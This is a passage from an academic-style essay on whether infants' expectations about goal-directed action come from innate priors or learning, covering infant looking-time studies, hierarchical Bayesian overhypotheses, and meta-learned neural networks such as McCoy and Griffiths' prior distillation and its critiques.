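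Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants expect agents to act efficiently. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle. After the researchers removed the barrier, infants looked longer when the small circle repeated the jump than when it took a new, straight path. Control infants, who had seen the same jumps with the barrier out of the way, showed no such difference. The display contained only moving shapes, so the expectation can't depend on having seen those particular agents before, which fits an abstract principle of rational action. But infants have spent a year watching people walk around furniture, and a learner could have generalised from that.

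Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) tested three-month-olds to try to reduce the role of experience. The infants wore mittens that stuck to toys, which let them pick up objects from a surface without barriers. They then watched someone reach over a barrier for an object. Afterward, they looked longer at an inefficient reach than at an efficient one. Infants without successful reaching practice showed no difference. The practice involved no barriers, so it can hardly have taught the infants that people go around obstacles only when they must. Skerry and colleagues suggest that infants already assume people act efficiently, and that practice helps them identify the goal of a reach.

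Of the three studies, this one supports core knowledge most strongly, though it still leaves room for learning. Three-month-olds have been watching people since birth, and they may have learned about efficiency that way and about reaching from doing it themselves. *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation* also provides evidence against a general expectation of efficiency. Preschoolers watched people grasp a hammer to pound a peg. Adults' eye movements, pupils and brain activity differed between efficient and awkward grips, but the children's did not. Choosing a grip is harder than choosing a path, so the two results are compatible if the principle is innate but children have to learn what counts as efficient in each kind of action.

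None of these studies tests theory revision, because the infants were too young to show one theory replacing another. Gopnik and Wellman's best evidence for such revision is the change in children's answers between ages three and five. A bias acquired in infancy doesn't explain that change unless the outer loop keeps updating the bias after infancy.

### Overhypotheses

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a Bayesian learner could acquire part of its prior. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. If the first marble from a new bag is black, the person can be fairly confident that the rest are too. The belief that each bag is uniform in colour is an overhypothesis, abstract knowledge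 that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers.

People can take the place of bags. Suppose a square sells only noodles and soup, and that the two are equally popular overall. As with ToMnet's random agents, a small α means that most customers stick to one food, and a large α means that most of them mix the two. After a new customer has bought noodles once, the probability that they will do so again is

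(α/2 + 1) / (α + 1)

(Here α is the total weight over both foods, not the weight of each.)

With α = 0.1 the probability is 0.95, and with α = 10 it is 0.55. An observer who doesn't know α can learn it from other customers. Suppose the observer thinks these two values are equally likely, then watches a customer choose the same food five times in a row. The probability of this is 0.91 if α is 0.1 and 0.13 if α is 10, so the odds in favour of 0.1 rise by a factor of 7.2. Three such customers raise the odds by a factor of about 370.

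| What the observer has seen of other people | Probability that a new person who chose noodles once will do so again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 |
| Three people who each chose one food five times | 0.95 |
| Three people who each chose one food three times and the other twice | 0.55 |

The evidence about the new person is the same in every row, so only experience with other people determines whether the single choice is informative. The hierarchical model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built for the infant benchmark does not learn from such experience, because they fixed its top-level priors. Kemp and colleagues show that a model with fixed top-level priors predicts the same thing about a new bag whatever the earlier bags contained.

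Learners can have a different overhypothesis for each feature. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues model, people imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, explaining that skin colour is uniform within a tribe while weight is not. Woodward's result could have a similar explanation. An infant who has watched many people reach might have learned that each person reaches fairly consistently for the same object, but in varying directions. Kemp and colleagues also extend their model to learn separate overhypotheses for different kinds of thing, which could explain why infants expect this of people and not of inanimate objects. Nobody has yet shown that infants acquire the expectation this way.

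There is direct evidence for a learned overhypothesis about words. Children come to expect that objects with the same name have the same shape. Smith and colleagues trained children in the laboratory to show this expectation before the age when it normally emerges.

In an earlier version of the work, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2006) offered hierarchical models as an answer to the question "where do the priors come from?" The answer is only partial, because learning α requires expectations about α, which also need a source. Kemp and colleagues propose adding levels until the highest is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. On this account, nativists and their critics disagree partly about how high the innate level is. The innate knowledge might be as specific as "people have goals" or only as general as "things in the same category vary less in some respects than in others".

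### Meta-learned models of cognition

A network can acquire something like an overhypothesis without separate levels. According to *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020), training a network on an environment of related tasks can be equivalent to hierarchical Bayesian inference. Binz and colleagues build a research programme on this. They propose that psychologists use meta-trained networks wherever they would have used a Bayesian model, and give four reasons:

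- A network can approximate the optimal answer when exact Bayesian inference would take too much computation.
- Training needs only samples from the environment, so researchers don't have to write down a prior.
- Researchers can limit the size of the network to study learners with limited resources.
- They can build findings about the brain into the network's architecture.

The second reason matters most for theory of mind. Binz and colleagues cite a Bayesian model of how people learn mathematical functions, whose designers assumed that 98.8 per cent of functions are linear, 1.1 per cent quadratic and 0.1 per cent non-linear in other ways. The model worked well, but nobody knows how often people encounter each kind of function. The true distribution of human goals and habits is also unknown, though researchers could train a network on recordings of what infants see of other people.

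Binz and colleagues distinguish this use of meta-learning as a tool from the theory that people meta-learn. They mostly defend its use as a tool, for which the fully trained network matters but its training history doesn't. They leave open how much human meta-learning is due to evolution rather than development. They also concede that a trained network has no formula to inspect and that researchers usually can't verify that it is optimal.

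*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries in 2024. Ong, Zhi-Xuan, Tenenbaum and Goodman proposed probabilistic programming, in which researchers write a model as a program with random choices, as another way to combine structured knowledge with learning from data. They recommended using Bayesian and neural approaches together. Nussenbaum and Hartley proposed using meta-learned models to test explanations of why learning changes during childhood, which would again take the training history into account. Prat and Lamm argued that the hard problem is knowing what to learn. Binz and colleagues organised their reply around the tension between data and architecture, since a network's bias can come from either. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, by Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, examines how much of the bias comes from the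 architecture and how much from the initial weights.

### Putting a chosen prior into a network

The best-developed attempt to combine the two approaches is the language experiment from the introduction, which McCoy and Griffiths published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their meta-training adjusts the network's starting weights θ. For each language, a copy of the network learns from some strings and takes a test on others. With a single step of learning, this is

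θ′ = θ − a × ∇L_train(θ)

θ ← θ − b × ∇L_test(θ′)

In the first line, the copy learns the language. In the second, the starting weights change so that a future copy would do better on the test after the same amount of learning. The numbers *a* and *b* set the step sizes.

Besides needing few examples, the network learned much faster than the Bayesian program. The program took between a minute and seven days for each language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes. This speed let McCoy and Griffiths train the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, which would have been too much for the program. On the full set, the distilled bias only reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the network's next-word predictions are, from 19.75 to 19.67. With a small network and one thirty-second of the data, it reduced perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2, as expected,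 since a bias matters most when data are scarce. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) used the same approach to give networks a bias for learning concepts.

#### Is it really a prior?

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that the procedure gives the network a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas McCoy and Griffiths's network only begins at a good starting point and then minimises its ordinary loss, with nothing to keep it near that point. The network had learned each language after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued training to 55 passes, it overfitted, and its loss on new strings rose while its loss on the training strings fell.

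They also object that the original test considered only the 25 most frequent strings. In one language, every string is a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 As, the network got a perfect score on the original test. But it correctly predicted where a string ends only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule and would be right for any number. After training on ten strings, the longest with four As, the network was right up to 51. The failure of more data to bring the network closer to the rule is what one would expect if the useful bias lay in the starting point and training gradually eroded it.

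Even so, getting from four As to 51 is impressive generalisation, so the network clearly had a helpful bias. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, offer another explanation of that bias. They think meta-training gives a network reusable mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simple languages. They found that training on a single language could help as much as training on 5,000, provided that the language required a useful mechanism. If the network had adopted its training distribution as a prior, that prior would have covered only the one language, and the network should have done terribly on others. The benefit disappeared when they used a type of network that can't count well.

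The single language was more varied than it sounds, because Goodale and colleagues reassigned the symbols for each round of training and tested the copies on longer strings than those in their training data. The result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the bias copies the training distribution. If the same is true of agents, an observer trained on just one kind of agent might learn a way to keep track of what someone has seen and use it on many other kinds. The observer would then have a useful bias about minds without having learned how common each type of person is.

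The objection about overfitting doesn't apply to every kind of meta-learning. ToMnet doesn't change its weights when it meets a new agent, so it can't drift away from a learned starting point. Binz and colleagues focus on such networks because, of the methods they list, only this one leads to Bayes-optimal learning. The failure on long strings is a more general worry because the networks tested on the infant benchmark also relied on rules that broke down outside their training.

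### Explaining the bias or moving the question

A researcher might explain why infants expect efficient action by pointing out that a network trained on efficient agents learns to predict it. That explanation depends on why the training agents were efficient, and in a simulation they are efficient because the researcher made them so. McCoy and Griffiths likewise chose the prior that generated their training languages, and they say that their use of meta-learning is not a hypothesis about how people acquired their biases.

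For real infants, the answer could be that most people move efficiently, which researchers can check. Moving the question to the training distribution is therefore progress if they can measure that distribution independently. A network trained on recordings of what infants see would support the learning account if it acquired the infants' expectations without being given them. The support would be stronger if the network also predicted how expectations differ between infants with different experience. When evolution is the outer loop, the training distribution is our ancestors' lives, which makes the account much harder to test.

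Prat and Lamm's objection also applies here. ToMnet's designers grouped the data by agent and trained the network to predict actions. Infants have to pick out agents and actions from everything else they see, and recognise the same person from one day to the next. They probably need innate help with that, in which case meta-learning explains only part of the bias and some core knowledge is still needed.

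Whether a bias can replace a prior also depends on which of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation is meant. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and its right solution, the algorithmic level describes the procedure, and the implementation level describes the hardware. Griffiths et al. (2024) argue that Bayesian models and neural networks are complementary because Bayesian models usually belong to the computational level and neural networks to the algorithmic one. On this view, "infants expect efficient action" describes the bias, and a trained network shows how a brain-like system could acquire and use it, so the description is still needed. Kemp and colleagues point out that when a neural network succeeds, it is hard to tell which overhypotheses are responsible.

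Bayesian models and meta-learned networks can still make different predictions, because a network need not behave like a Bayesian learner with any prior. Binz and colleagues describe a network with a single hidden unit that reproduced several human errors in reasoning about probability, such as ignoring how common something was to begin with. If children's mistakes about minds resembled the shortcuts of a small network more than the inferences of a rational observer, the learned bias would explain something the prior does not.

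### Eight trials and thousands of episodes

On the infant benchmark, the infants saw eight short videos, and the networks also saw just eight videos of each test agent. These videos belong to the inner loop. The networks' 28,000 training episodes belong to the outer loop, and their counterpart is everything the infants had seen before they came to the laboratory.

An infant who is awake for ten hours a day and sees one goal-directed action a minute will have seen about 200,000 by the age of 11 months. This rough guess is several times the size of the benchmark's training set but far short of ToMnet's 32 million examples, so Jara-Ettinger's objection to ToMnet as a model of infants still holds. At the same rate, an infant would have seen tens of thousands of actions by three months, which is why the mitten study can't rule out learning by observation.

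Infants and the networks differ in both the kind and the amount of experience they learn from, and the difference in kind is harder to dismiss. The networks were trained on the same sort of shapes that appeared in the test, while the infants had watched people and then applied what they knew to circles on a screen. Most infants also see a few people very often. In the regression experiments, networks trained on a few tasks with many examples of each memorised instead of generalising. Infants may avoid this because each person they see pursues many goals in many situations, or because infants start with something more abstract than a network does.

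An experiment modelled on the noodle example could test whether infants learn across agents. One group would watch several agents that each always choose one object, with the object differing between agents. A second group would watch agents that each switch between objects. Both groups would then see a new agent choose one object and, on the next trial, the other. If infants can learn overhypotheses about agents from a few minutes of video, the first group should look longer at the switch than the second. Equal looking times would be less informative, because so little video might not outweigh months of watching people.
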